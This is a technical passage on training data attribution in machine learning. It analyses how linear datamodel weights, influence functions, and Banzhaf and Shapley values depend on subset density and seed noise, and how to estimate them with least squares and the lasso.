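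Heidari and colleagues record the log probability of the final answer in their arithmetic task, averaged over 31 starting numbers. This is minus the loss, so it flattens as the answer becomes certain. The small transformers also generate their own intermediate steps, always taking the most likely number, so a slight change in training can switch a step and make the final log probability jump. With 24 training groups and 1,024 observed subsets, a linear datamodel with a correction for subset size left 67 per cent of the variance unexplained on new subsets. One of their tensor models, which allow interactions of any degree, left 7 per cent. Taking a logarithm was therefore not enough to remove the interactions, but the task was built to contain strong ones, so the result can't be used to estimate how common they are elsewhere. Without the same linear fit to log-odds, it is unclear how much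 of the 67 per cent comes from the flattening.

### Averaging over training runs

f is an average over training runs, so a single run gives only a noisy estimate of it. The number of runs needed per subset depends on the purpose. Ilyas and colleagues trained one network per subset to fit their datamodels, because the regression averages the noise across subsets and a new subset gives more information about the datamodel's weights than a repeat. They averaged 100 networks per subset to compare predictions with f, 20 for each removal experiment, and 10,000 for the full CIFAR-10 training set, which was the baseline for every removal. Saunshi and colleagues used 10 networks per subset in their experiments.

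The standard error of an average over T runs is the standard deviation of a single run divided by √T. If single-run margins have a standard deviation of 1, then 20 runs give a standard error of 0.22 and 100 runs give 0.10. Deleting one image from a large training set might shift the average margin by 0.01. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.01 would take 20,000 runs with the image and 20,000 without it.

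The result also depends on whether one averages over runs before or after changing scale. If half the runs give log-odds of 6 and half give −2, the average log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average probability is 0.56. Ilyas and colleagues count an image as misclassified when its average margin is below zero, and note that this does not mean most runs get it wrong. Averaging correctness over runs can also helpfully raise the degree-one share. If the margin in the two-example table had normal seed noise with a standard deviation of 2, the fraction of correct runs would be 0.16, 0.84 or nearly 1 instead of 0, 1 or 1, and the degree-one share would rise from 67 to 84 per cent.

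Fixing the seed avoids averaging but may make f much rougher. With a fixed batch size, removing one example changes when later examples appear in training, and small differences can grow until training produces a very different network. In the extreme case, each change of subset alters the output as unpredictably as a new seed would. The seed noise then becomes part of f, with its variance spread over all 2^N Fourier coefficients, nearly all of them of high degree. If that variance equals the variance of the averaged function, a degree-one share of 95 per cent falls to about 47 per cent. Heidari and colleagues fit each seed separately, and their results suggest that the problem was small in their case. Such noise would be unpredictable on new subsets, yet their best model left only 7 per cent of the variance unexplained.

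### Attributing the whole distribution

The average output over training runs can stay the same while individual runs become much less reliable. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues proposed predicting how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs changes with the training set. They define an example's influence as a difference between the distributions with and without it. This difference can be the change in the mean, as in a datamodel, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

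These measures can rank examples differently. For two normal distributions, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If removing an example shifts the mean by 1 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the distance is 1. If removing another shifts the mean by only 0.1 but raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2, the distance is about 1.5. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence changed the mean only modestly but made the outputs far more variable. A different point had the largest effect on the mean.

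They also compared averaging over seeds with fixing the seed on CIFAR-10. They removed the 5,000 training images estimated from gradients to be most harmful to a vision transformer's validation loss, choosing them either separately for each seed or by their average effect over 10 seeds. Both methods improved accuracy, and averaging gave the larger mean improvement. This supports averaging for choosing data, though the experiment did not test a datamodel fitted to random subsets.

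The Fourier analysis extends to distributions without new theory. For any threshold t, we can record 1 if a run's margin is above t and 0 otherwise. The average over seeds is the probability that a run's margin exceeds t, which is an ordinary output function with its own Fourier coefficients. Together, the probabilities for every t describe the whole distribution, and t = 0 gives correctness. However, each of these functions lies between 0 and 1, so it can saturate, which is a reason to prefer the margin itself.

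## Choosing what fraction of the data each subset keeps

The sampling density p is the fraction of the training set that each subset keeps. An example's weight is its average effect on the output over random subsets. Most effects depend on which other examples are in the subset, so changing p can change every weight. For outputs with a threshold, an exact formula describes how the weights depend on p.

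### Where a weight is largest

Suppose a model classifies a test point correctly when its subset contains at least m of k supporting examples. Adding one of them changes the output only when exactly m−1 of the other k−1 are already there. There are C(k−1, m−1) ways to choose those m−1 examples, and each has probability p^(m−1)·(1−p)^(k−m). Every supporting example therefore has the weight

θ = C(k−1, m−1)·p^(m−1)·(1−p)^(k−m).

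For m = 5 and k = 20, the weight is about 0.080 at p = 0.1, 0.22 at p = 0.21, 0.0074 at p = 0.5 and 0.0000011 at p = 0.75. The weight varies by a factor of nearly 200,000 even though the images and the training procedure stay the same. The table gives the weight under several rules. Its last column, p = 1, shows the effect of deleting one example from the full training set.

| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
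|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 2 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| At least 1 of 20 | 0.135 | 0.014 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0 |
| At least 5 of 20 | 0.080 | 0.218 | 0.007 | <0.001 | 0 |
| At least 10 of 20 | <0.001 | 0.005 | 0.176 | 0.007 | 0 |
| At least 15 of 20 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.022 | 0.202 | 0 |
| All 20 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.004 | 1 |

Each weight peaks at p = (m−1)/(k−1). When p is much higher, the subset nearly always has enough supporting examples without the one being weighted, and when p is much lower, it nearly always has too few even with that example.

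Weights below 0.001 would be hard to detect in any realistic experiment. If single-run outputs have a standard deviation of σ, then M runs at density p give each weight a standard error of about σ/√(M·p(1−p)). Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million CIFAR-10 networks at a density of 10 per cent, 750,000 at 20 per cent, 300,000 at 50 per cent and 600,000 at 75 per cent. With σ = 1, the standard error would be between 0.0027 and 0.0037 at all four densities. It varies so little because the rarer outcome for each image, being included at low densities or left out at high ones, occurs in 150,000 runs at every density.

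A weight divided by its standard error is s·θ·√M/σ, where s·θ is the Fourier coefficient of that single example. If σ stays the same, an example is easiest to detect at the density where its coefficient is largest, which is slightly different from the density where its weight is largest. For k interchangeable examples, where one is enough, the weight is (1−p)^(k−1), which grows as p falls towards zero. But at very low densities, hardly any run contains the example. The coefficient √(p(1−p))·(1−p)^(k−1) accounts for both effects and is largest at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.25 for two examples and 0.025 for 20. In the general case, where m of the k examples are needed, the same calculation gives p = (m − ½)/k. The average subset then has m − ½ supporting examples, halfway between the largest number that fails and the smallest that succeeds.

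Large redundant groups are therefore hard to study with random subsets that sample images individually. At p = 0.025, a CIFAR-10 subset has only 1,250 images. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, accuracy fell from 93 per cent on the full training set to 72 per cent on a tenth of it, so weights at p = 0.025 would describe a much weaker classifier than the one of interest.

### How weights drift as the density changes

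Two derivative rules describe the effect of density for any output function. Both use F(x_1, …, x_N), the expected output when each example i has its own inclusion probability x_i. The N weights are the components of F's gradient at (p, …, p). Game theorists call F the *multilinear extension* of f because it is linear in each x_i when the other probabilities are fixed.

Raising p raises every x_i at once, so by the chain rule the slope of the mean output is the sum of the weights:

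dE[f]/dp = θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_N.

By Russo's formula, the slope of the mean output as a function of p, the fraction of the data each subset keeps, equals the sum of the weights. For a rule that outputs 1 when the subset includes at least 5 of 20 examples and 0 otherwise, the mean output rises from 0.04 at p = 0.1 to 0.76 at p = 0.3. At p = 0.21, each of the 20 weights is about 0.22, so the slope is about 4.4.

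The formula also gives the average weight in a real experiment without fitting a datamodel. Ilyas and colleagues report CIFAR-10 accuracies of 71.60, 81.62, 89.61, 91.77 and 93.00 per cent at densities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With test accuracy as the output, the sum of the weights of all 50,000 training images averages about 1.00 between p = 0.1 and p = 0.2, but only 0.05 between p = 0.75 and p = 1. The average image's weight falls by a factor of about 20, from 0.00002 to 0.000001. These are net figures, in which harmful images offset helpful ones.

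For the drift of a single weight, the chain rule applies again. The slope of θ_i in the direction x_j is the average amount by which example j changes the effect of example i, and this equals their pair coefficient divided by p(1−p). Adding over all the other examples gives

dθ_i/dp = Σ_{j≠i} f̂({i,j})/(p(1−p)).

When two examples are both needed, the weight is p, so this slope is 1. When either example is enough, the weight is 1−p, so the slope is −1. Under the 5-of-20 rule, the slope changes sign as p increases. Each of the other 19 examples contributes about +0.098 to it at p = 0.1 and about −0.0086 at p = 0.5. The same two images are therefore synergistic when subsets usually have too few supporting examples and redundant when they usually have plenty.

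A weight that stays constant as p changes is imperfect evidence of additivity, because the rule involves only a sum, where interactions can cancel. For example, let f = z1·z2 + (z1 + z3 − z1·z3). Example 1 needs example 2 in the first term and is interchangeable with example 3 in the second. Its weight is p + (1−p) = 1 at every density, even though it takes part in two interactions.

At p = 1, θ_i is the leave-one-out effect, which is f with all examples minus f with all but example i. At p = 0, it is the effect of adding example i to an empty training set. A datamodel fitted at an intermediate density describes a case between these two. Ilyas and colleagues listed a theory of how density affects datamodels as an open problem. The two rules provide a good part of that theory for subsets drawn independently.

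### Starting from the full training set

Influence functions start at the p = 1 end. They use the gradient and curvature of the loss to estimate how the output would respond to a slight change in one example's weight in training, without any retraining. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, connect them with linear datamodels. Their units are whole training tasks, each included independently with probability p, and f is the loss on a target task. They extend f to fractional task weights and expand it around the full set. Let g_i be the rate at which the output changes with the weight of task i, and let H_ij be the second derivatives, all measured at the full set. Proposition 3.1 states that, apart from the errors discussed below, the datamodel's weight is

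θ_i ≈ g_i − (1−p)·Σ_j H_ij + ((1−2p)/2)·H_ii.

The sum includes j = i. Collecting the two terms in H_ii gives a form that is easier to interpret:

θ_i ≈ (g_i − H_ii/2) − (1−p)·Σ_{j≠i} H_ij.

The first bracket does not depend on p. It estimates the leave-one-out effect to second order, and the −H_ii/2 term corrects for the difference between removing a task completely and lowering its weight slightly. The second part is the drift rule applied from p = 1 downwards, with the interactions held at their full-set values. In the multilinear extension H_ii is zero, and the formula then gives the exact weights, p and 1−p, for the two two-example functions.

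The approximation can fail badly when larger groups interact. Under the 5-of-20 rule, deleting any 15 of the supporting examples leaves the output unchanged, so all derivatives of the multilinear extension at the full set are zero up to order 15. The formula therefore gives a weight of zero at every density, but the true weight at p = 0.21 is 0.22. Proposition 3.1 accounts for this with an error term proportional to c·K^(3/2)/p, where K is the number of tasks and c bounds the third derivatives. For 50,000 separate images, K^(3/2) is about 11 million, so the guarantee is more useful for dozens of tasks than for CIFAR-10.

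If the interactions are also close to zero, the datamodel's weights, the influence functions and the leave-one-out effects should all agree. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a binary classification problem in which the first-order approximation holds. Leave-one-out retraining had a correlation of 0.98 with the datamodel's weights and 0.97 with influence functions, and those two estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. Because they picked a nearly linear problem, the result confirms the algebra but does not show how often real problems are nearly linear.

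On harder problems, the two methods can differ substantially in how well they predict a model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outputs over random subsets. On a modular arithmetic task with a quadratic formula, linear datamodels scored 0.44 and influence functions 0.01. On a task about coin flips, where the training units were examples in a language model's prompt, the scores were 0.43 and 0.05. The scores were much closer on a set of robot manipulation tasks, at 0.76 and 0.71. Interactions could explain part of the gap, but influence functions also assume that training has reached a well-behaved minimum of the loss, an assumption that deep networks often violate.

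Zhang and colleagues also tried to control the second-order terms on the quadratic task. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the loss became steadily more curved during training, and the linear datamodel's score on subsets at a density of 0.9 fell to 0.01. With two optimisers that limit curvature, the score stayed roughly constant. This suggests that smoother training makes outputs more additive. It does not test the drift formula, because they measured curvature with respect to the network's parameters, while H in the proposition is with respect to the task weights.

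### Banzhaf, Shapley and average marginal effect

Several well-known scores for valuing training data, from a family called *semivalues*, are averages of θ_i(p) over different choices of density. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes a semivalue as the expected effect of adding an example to a random subset whose size follows a chosen distribution. The Banzhaf value uses a binomial distribution, which results from including each example independently with probability p = 0.5. The Shapley value makes every size equally likely.

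The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. With 50,000 training images, about 97 per cent of subsets contain between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the images, so the Banzhaf value almost entirely reflects training on about half the data.

Marichal and Mathonet interpret the Banzhaf and Shapley values as centres of mass of the weighted indices. Averaging the slope of F over all combinations of inclusion probabilities gives the Banzhaf value, because the slope is linear in each probability and its average therefore equals its value at the centre of the cube, (½, …, ½). Averaging only along the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal, gives the Shapley value. By Russo's formula, the Shapley values of all the examples add up to the output on the full training set minus the output on the empty one.

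For the m-of-k rule, this total is 1 and the k supporting examples share it equally, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k whatever the threshold m. With k = 20, each of the 20 images has a value of 0.05 whether the model needs 5 of them or 15. Averaging over all densities avoids missing a group because of a poor choice of p, but the resulting score doesn't show at which training set sizes an example matters.

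Robustness to seed noise is an argument for p = 0.5. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, define a semivalue's *safety margin* as the smallest change to the 2^n outputs that can reverse the order of two examples. They measure the change as the length of a vector with one entry per subset, and assume that the better example is ahead by at least τ on average at every subset size. Leave-one-out has a margin of τ. The Banzhaf value has a margin of τ·2^(n/2−1), and they prove that no semivalue does better. Their calculation extends to any density p, where the margin is

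τ/(p² + (1−p)²)^((n−2)/2).

With 20 examples, it is 512τ at p = 0.5, 69τ at p = 0.75, 6τ at p = 0.9 and τ at p = 1. The Shapley value's margin is 13τ. (An adversary who splits the change between two subsets can lower all of these by a factor of √2, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

The theorem helps less with choosing a density than it appears from these numbers. It assumes a lead at every subset size, which excludes the cases where the choice matters most. For example, under the 5-of-20 rule, swapping a supporting image for an irrelevant one changes nothing in subsets that contain nearly all the data, so the lead is zero at those sizes and the theorem does not apply. The margin also covers the worst possible errors, not the random variation between training runs.

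Wang and Jia tested the effect of training noise more directly. They computed values for 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five repetitions that differed only in training randomness. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out. They then used each score to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets. The Banzhaf value was best on only six. On the Wind dataset it scored 0.36 against 0.57 for the Shapley value, so a stable score can still average over the wrong subsets for the task.

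Part of the stability probably comes from how Wang and Jia estimate the Banzhaf value. They take the average output of all runs that include an example and subtract the average of all runs that don't, so every run contributes to every example's value. This reuse works at any single density, since θ_i = E[f | i present] − E[f | i absent] holds for every p, although Wang and Jia present it as an advantage that only the Banzhaf value has.

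The subtraction fails when the averages mix runs at different densities. Suppose f = z1, so example 2 is irrelevant, and half the runs use p = 0.1 and half use p = 0.9. When example 2 is present, p is probably 0.9, so the average output is 0.82. When it is absent, p is probably 0.1, and the average is 0.18. The irrelevant example therefore appears to have an effect of 0.64.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, solve this with a different coding. In a run at density p, they code an example as 1/p if present and −1/(1−p) if absent, with both values multiplied by the same constant. This variable averages zero at every density, so it no longer reveals which density the run used. Its regression coefficient equals, up to a known factor, the average of θ_i(p) over the chosen mixture of densities, which they call the *average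 marginal effect*.

Mixing subsets that keep different fractions of the data is useful when the right fraction is unknown. Lin and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10 and recorded the score of the wrong label on one poisoned test image. The score rose from zero to one as the subsets grew from about 10 to 50 per cent of the data. Removing up to half of the data at random didn't change the score, so a datamodel fitted at 75 per cent would have had almost no effect to measure. An equal mixture of p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 avoids this problem. It gives average marginal effects of 0.066, 0.063 and 0.065 under the rules that require 5, 10 and 15 of 20 examples.

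Knowing the weights at every density is not enough to determine f. Leaving aside its value on the empty set, a function of n examples is described by 2^n − 1 numbers. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) proves that all semivalues together fix at most n² − n + 1 of these, or 13 of 15 for four examples. The missing numbers concern which examples are paired with which. Heidari and colleagues discuss a function that is 1 when at least one of examples 1 and 2 and at least one of examples 3 and 4 are present, and 0 otherwise. They note that different functions can have identical individual scores. If the interchangeable pairs are instead 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, every weight is still (1−p)(2p − p²) at every density p. But deleting examples 1 and 2 from the full set lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the original function and leaves it at 1 in the other.

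*What Semivalues Cannot See* attributes this limit to the requirement that a score treat all examples alike. A set of scores that give examples different weights can determine the whole function. For datamodels, this suggests varying the inclusion probability between groups of examples as well as between runs.

### Experiments at four densities

Ilyas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by intuition. For a typical photograph, such as a plane against a blue sky, large subsets nearly always contain enough similar images, so the datamodel gives no single image much weight even if together they matter a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of these images, so the datamodel can give each one a share of the effect. When the output for an unusual photograph depends on only a few training images, small subsets rarely contain those images, and their effect is harder to separate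 from the effects of other images.

They illustrate this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test point the label of the closest training point. At high densities, only points very close to the test point receive noticeable weight, and at low densities the weight spreads over a wide neighbourhood. Adding the j-th nearest point can change the prediction only if all j−1 nearer points are absent, which has probability (1−p)^(j−1). For the tenth nearest point, this is 0.39 at p = 0.1, 0.002 at p = 0.5 and 0.000004 at p = 0.75. A point's weight is this probability times the average change in the output when that point supplies the label instead of the next nearest one in the subset.

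They also simulated a linear regression on 125 data points with 150 binary features, each present in 10 to 50 per cent of the points. They fitted datamodels to a million random subsets and compared the predicted and actual effects of removing every point with a given feature. The rarer the feature, the higher the density at which the predictions were most accurate. This supports the direction of the effect, but we can't infer from a regression on 125 points which density suits an image classifier.

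For real networks, the evidence is mainly visual. In one example, the 10 per cent datamodel gave high weight to a set of near-duplicates of the test image that the 50 per cent datamodel missed, and in other examples the reverse happened. The formula for interchangeable examples predicts the first pattern, since it gives each of five near-duplicates a weight of 0.66 at p = 0.1 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues found no single density that was best for every use. For CIFAR-10, they chose 50 per cent for predicting the effect of removing training images and 20 per cent for grouping similar images. For predicting the effect of removals from Functional Map of the World, a set of 21,404 satellite images in 62 classes, they chose 75 per cent. Models trained on a fifth of the satellite images were 15 per cent accurate, compared with 34 per cent for models trained on all of them, so a low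 density would have been a poor choice there.

The drift rule could be tested on these networks without any new training. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) released the subsets, margins and fitted datamodels for every density, along with 10,000 more models per setting for evaluation. Downloading everything except the full logits costs about $53. The fitted weights are not directly comparable across densities because the lasso shrinks them by different amounts. With λ = 0.01, it shrinks them by 0.020 at p = 0.5 and by 0.056 at p = 0.1. A fair comparison would start from the margins and estimate the weights without a penalty.

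Density also affects tests that compare attribution methods. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) computed linear datamodeling scores at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The scores differed, but they changed with regularisation strength in a similar way at each density. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) reports larger differences between densities for the contributors to an art-generation model's training data. Ranking contributors by the average aesthetic score of their images had a rank correlation with retraining of 0.15 at 25 per cent and 0.03 at 75 per cent. When they were ranked by their best image, the correlation fell from 0.09 to −0.09. A test at one density may therefore be a poor guide to a method's accuracy at another.

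### Subsets of one fixed size

Most experiments still draw subsets of a fixed size. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the linear datamodeling score using subsets that contain exactly a fraction α of the training set. As with random halves, fixing the size leaves the overall level of the weights undetermined at any density. If every subset has n examples, adding any number c to every weight and subtracting c·n from the constant changes no prediction at that size, so only the differences between weights are meaningful.

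The level matters when someone uses the weights to forecast the effect of removing examples, because removal changes the subset's size. The forecast for removing r examples shifts by c·r. With c = 0.0001, the shift is only 0.002 for 20 images but 1 for 10,000.

In practice, the penalty sets the level of the weights. Among equally accurate solutions, a weak ridge penalty selects the one that minimizes the sum of squared weights, so their mean is zero. A weak lasso penalty minimizes the sum of absolute weights instead, so their median is zero. The lasso therefore gives the right level if more than half of the training images are irrelevant to a test image, as is plausible for CIFAR-10. Ridge gives the irrelevant images small weights of the opposite sign to offset those of the relevant images.

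By Russo's formula, the missing information is the slope of the mean output in p, which cannot be estimated from subsets of a single size. With runs at two nearby sizes, the difference in mean output divided by the difference in density estimates the sum of the weights. Including each example independently also works in principle, but in a large dataset the sizes vary so little that the estimate is noisy. With 50,000 images and p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the density is only 0.22 percentage points. Deliberately mixing two sizes, such as 45 and 55 per cent, would give a much more accurate estimate of the sum.

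### Picking a density

For questions about deleting a few examples from the full training set, higher densities are closer to the target but require more computation. If training time is proportional to the subset's size and the noise stays the same, the total computation for a given standard error is proportional to p·1/(p(1−p)), or 1/(1−p). Compared with p = 0.5, this is twice as much at p = 0.75, ten times as much at p = 0.95, and 50 times as much at p = 0.99. For both two-example functions, the gap between the weight and the deletion effect is 1−p, so halving the gap doubles the computation.

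Fitting at two densities can estimate the weights at p = 1 with less compute. A straight line through the weights at p = 0.5 and p = 0.75 gives 2·θ(0.75) − θ(0.5) at p = 1. This correctly gives 1 for the pair that are both needed and 0 for the interchangeable pair. It fails when larger groups interact. Under the 10-of-20 rule, it gives about −0.16, though the true deletion effect is zero. The estimate's standard error is also about 2.2 times that of a single weight. Still, a large difference between the two sets of weights shows that interactions are too strong for one datamodel to describe both densities.

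When the aim is to find all the images that support a prediction, including redundant ones, the density p should be near the point where the output starts to fail. A pilot experiment can locate this point by training a few hundred networks on subsets of widely varying size and measuring how the average output for each test input depends on p. By Russo's formula, the sum of the weights is largest where this curve is steepest. The curve can also be flat because positive and negative weights cancel, so a flat curve alone does not justify ignoring a density. The steep region differs between test inputs, and the same networks are used for all of them, so a mixture of three or four densities is often better than one.

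Without a pilot, p = 0.5 is a sensible default. It gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of runs, and networks trained on half the data are usually still good classifiers. Large groups of near-duplicates are hard to detect at this or any other practical density, so it is better to cluster similar images first and include or exclude each cluster as a whole than to change p. A group of 20 interchangeable images, each with a weight of 0.0000019 at p = 0.5, then becomes a single unit with a weight of 1.

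## Estimating the coefficients from a limited number of training runs

Every weight θ_i is an average over all possible subsets, but an experiment samples only a few of them. Suppose researchers draw M subsets at density p, train one network on each, and record the outputs. Each output is f(z) plus seed noise, so the variance of these single-run outputs, σ², is the sum of B_1, the residual, and the variance of the seed noise.

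### Comparing runs with and without an example

The simplest estimate of θ_i is the difference in average output between the runs that include example i and the runs that don't. We can use the same M runs for every example.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this estimator to test whether networks must memorise rare and atypical examples to classify well. They needed the influence of every training example on the accuracy at every test example, and deleting training examples one at a time would have taken far too much computation. Instead, they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70 per cent of the training set. Using 70 per cent rather than half brings the estimate closer to the effect of deleting an example from the full training set, but makes the standard error slightly larger.

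About pM runs include example i and (1−p)M leave it out. In a large training set, one example hardly changes the variance, so it is close to σ² in both groups. The variance of the difference is therefore

σ²/(pM) + σ²/((1−p)M) = σ²/(M·p(1−p)),

and its square root is the standard error used earlier to compare densities, σ/√(M·p(1−p)). Correctness has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard errors in Feldman and Zhang's experiments were at most 0.017 for CIFAR-100 and 0.024 for ImageNet. That is precise enough to find a training image that changes the accuracy on a test image by 0.3, but not one that changes it by 0.01.

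With σ = 1, p = 0.5 and M = 300,000, the standard error is 0.0037. Running a separate experiment this precise for each of 50,000 images would take 15 billion runs.

Finding the non-zero weights among 50,000 images requires a strict cut-off. If every true weight were zero, about 2,300 estimates would still be more than two standard errors from zero. The largest of N normal errors is typically around √(2·ln N) standard errors, which is 4.65 for N = 50,000. A cut-off at that level is about 0.017, and it still gives a false positive by chance for about one test image in six. An image whose true weight is exactly 0.017 has an even chance of passing. Halving the cut-off takes four times as many runs.

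The number of runs needed also depends on how the error is measured. Wang and Jia show that, for the Banzhaf value, the number needed to keep the largest error below a given bound grows only logarithmically with N, while the number needed to bound the length of the whole error vector grows almost linearly. Predicting the output for a new subset is harder because the prediction sums thousands of estimated weights, whose errors add about N·σ²/M to its expected squared error. With fewer runs than examples (M < N), this is more than σ², so the prediction is worse than always guessing the mean, even if the largest weights are easy to identify.

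### Interactions as noise

A recorded output has the form

y = f̂(∅) + Σ_i f̂({i})·φ_i + (interactions) + (seed noise).

Over random subsets, the interaction terms average to zero and are uncorrelated with every φ_i. Seed noise has the same two properties, so a linear regression can't distinguish the two. Their combined variance, τ², is the residual plus the variance of the seed noise.

Training repeatedly on the same subset separates seed noise from interactions, because averaging the runs reduces the noise but leaves the interactions unchanged. For estimating weights, though, runs on new subsets reduce the error more than repeated runs do. With a fixed total of R runs and T runs per subset, the squared standard error is proportional to (T·Var f + V)/R, where V is the variance of the seed noise. If Var f is 0.6 and V is 0.4, training 10 networks per subset instead of one makes the squared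 standard error 6.4 times as large.

Seed noise can hide a weight that would otherwise be easy to detect. Under the 5-of-20 rule at p = 0.5, each supporting example has a weight of 0.0074. Without seed noise, 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.0015, so the weight is nearly five standard errors from zero. Seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the standard error to 0.0062, so the weight is only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

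### Least squares

Ordinary least squares fits the constant and all N weights together by minimising the squared error on the recorded runs. With unlimited runs, it gives the same weights as the difference between averages. In a finite sample, some pairs of examples appear together more often than others by chance, and least squares corrects for this.

Suppose f = z1·z2, with 1,000 runs at p = 0.5. Example 1 is present in 500 runs, and example 2 is present in 270 of those and in 230 of the other 500. The average output is 270/500 = 0.54 with example 1 and 0 without it, so the difference between averages is 0.54. This includes some of example 2's effect, because example 2 is present 8 percentage points more often in the runs with example 1. Least squares gives both examples the same weight w, where w + 0.08·w = 0.54, so w = 0.5, the true weight. Over many such experiments, the standard error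 is about 0.022 for the difference between averages and 0.016 for least squares.

This correction requires more runs than examples. There are N + 1 unknowns, so with fewer runs than that, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the recorded outputs exactly. With only slightly more runs, the solution is unique but fits much of the noise. When N is large, the standard error of each least-squares weight is approximately

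τ/√((M − N)·p(1−p)).

Least squares removes B_1 from the noise but reduces the effective number of runs by N. It is more precise than the difference between averages when B_1/σ² is greater than N/M. With 50,000 training images, the individual effects of the images must together explain more than half of the single-run variance if M = 100,000, and more than a sixth if M = 300,000.

Zhang and colleagues bound the error of least squares when the weights are for K training tasks instead of individual examples. With M training runs, the sampling error of the whole weight vector is at most proportional to √((K + log(1/δ))/M), with probability 1 − δ. To keep this bound constant, the number of runs must grow roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. Their proof assumes outputs without noise, so variation between random seeds would add to the error.

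### The lasso when few examples matter

If only k of the N examples have non-zero weights, most of the error in a least-squares prediction comes from estimating the weights that are truly zero. The lasso sets many of these weights to exactly zero.

The number of runs this saves can be estimated roughly. To set the estimates of the zero weights to zero, the penalty has to exceed the largest of N chance fluctuations, which is about √(2·ln N) standard errors. Each of the k nonzero weights then has a squared error proportional to ln N/M, and the others have almost none. The total squared error is therefore proportional to k·ln N/M instead of N/M, so the number of runs needed is on the order of k·log N. If k stays the same, doubling the training set from 50,000 to 100,000 examples raises that number by about 6 per cent.

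Lin and colleagues prove a bound of this form for outputs between 0 and 1. If M is at least k(1 + ln(N/k)), then for a suitable λ the length of the error vector is below a constant times √(k·log N/M) with high probability. For k = 50 and N = 50,000, the condition requires only about 400 runs. But the constant is unspecified, so we can't tell from the theorem how many runs give useful accuracy.

The experiments on finding poisoned training data are a better guide. They used c·k·log₂N runs, with c between 8 and 48. With 10 poisoned images among 4,960, fewer than 1,000 runs found all ten, and 96 per cent of the flagged images were poisoned. With 50 poisoned images among 50,000, about 12,500 runs found 54 per cent of them, and 97 per cent of the flagged images were poisoned. Least squares would have needed more than 50,000 runs for a unique solution. Poisoning suits the lasso because a few planted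 images cause the error, whereas an ordinary prediction may depend on many more.

The lasso does not provide standard errors, so Lin and colleagues controlled false positives with *knockoffs*. For each real inclusion variable, they added a fake one that had the same inclusion probability but did not affect training. They then subtracted the fake variable's coefficient from the real one's, counting negative coefficients as zero, and selected the examples whose difference was above a threshold t. An irrelevant example's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of differences below −t estimates the number of false positives above t. They chose t to keep the estimated share of false positives low.

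Another option is to select examples with the lasso and then refit their weights by least squares. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this for experiments with fewer runs than examples, but warn that using the same runs for both steps can make the confidence intervals badly wrong. Selecting on half of the runs and refitting on the other half avoids this problem but leaves each step with less data.

### Rescaled variables for mixed densities

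When the runs mix several densities, these estimators need the coding that Lin and colleagues use for average marginal effects. With its constant written out, an example in a run at density p counts as

1/(√v·p) if present and −1/(√v·(1−p)) if absent,

where v is the average of 1/(p(1−p)) over the mixture. This is φ_i divided by s√v. The constant gives the variable a variance of one over the whole mixture, and different examples remain uncorrelated. Multiplying the regression coefficient by √v recovers the average marginal effect.

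For an equal mixture of the densities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, v is 5.21 and √v is 2.28. At p = 0.2, an example is coded as 2.19 if it is present and −0.55 if it is absent. At p = 0.8, these values are 0.55 and −2.19. If f = z1·z2, each example's weight at density p is p, so its average marginal effect across the mixture is 0.5 and its fitted coefficient is 0.5/2.28 ≈ 0.219.

Dividing by p(1−p) gives every density equal influence. With the simpler coding z_i − p, densities near 0.5 would have more influence on the regression because inclusion varies most there. Lin and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the simpler coding, up to a constant, and draws the extreme densities more often. In this example, it would use 0.2 and 0.8 for 30 per cent of the runs each, and 0.4 and 0.6 for 20 per cent each.

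Mixing densities causes two problems. First, the mean output usually changes with p, which adds noise unless the regression has a separate constant for each density, as in Lin and colleagues' knockoff procedure. Second, the rescaled values grow without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, as the Shapley value requires, v is infinite. Lin and colleagues therefore draw p between ε and 1 − ε, so their result approximates the Shapley value.

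### Many small weights

In practice, most weights are probably small rather than exactly zero. Lin and colleagues extend their guarantee to this case, provided that the absolute values of the weights outside the k largest have a small enough sum. The maximum allowed sum shrinks as M grows, so for a fixed k, more runs cannot reduce the guaranteed error below a limit proportional to their actual sum divided by √k.

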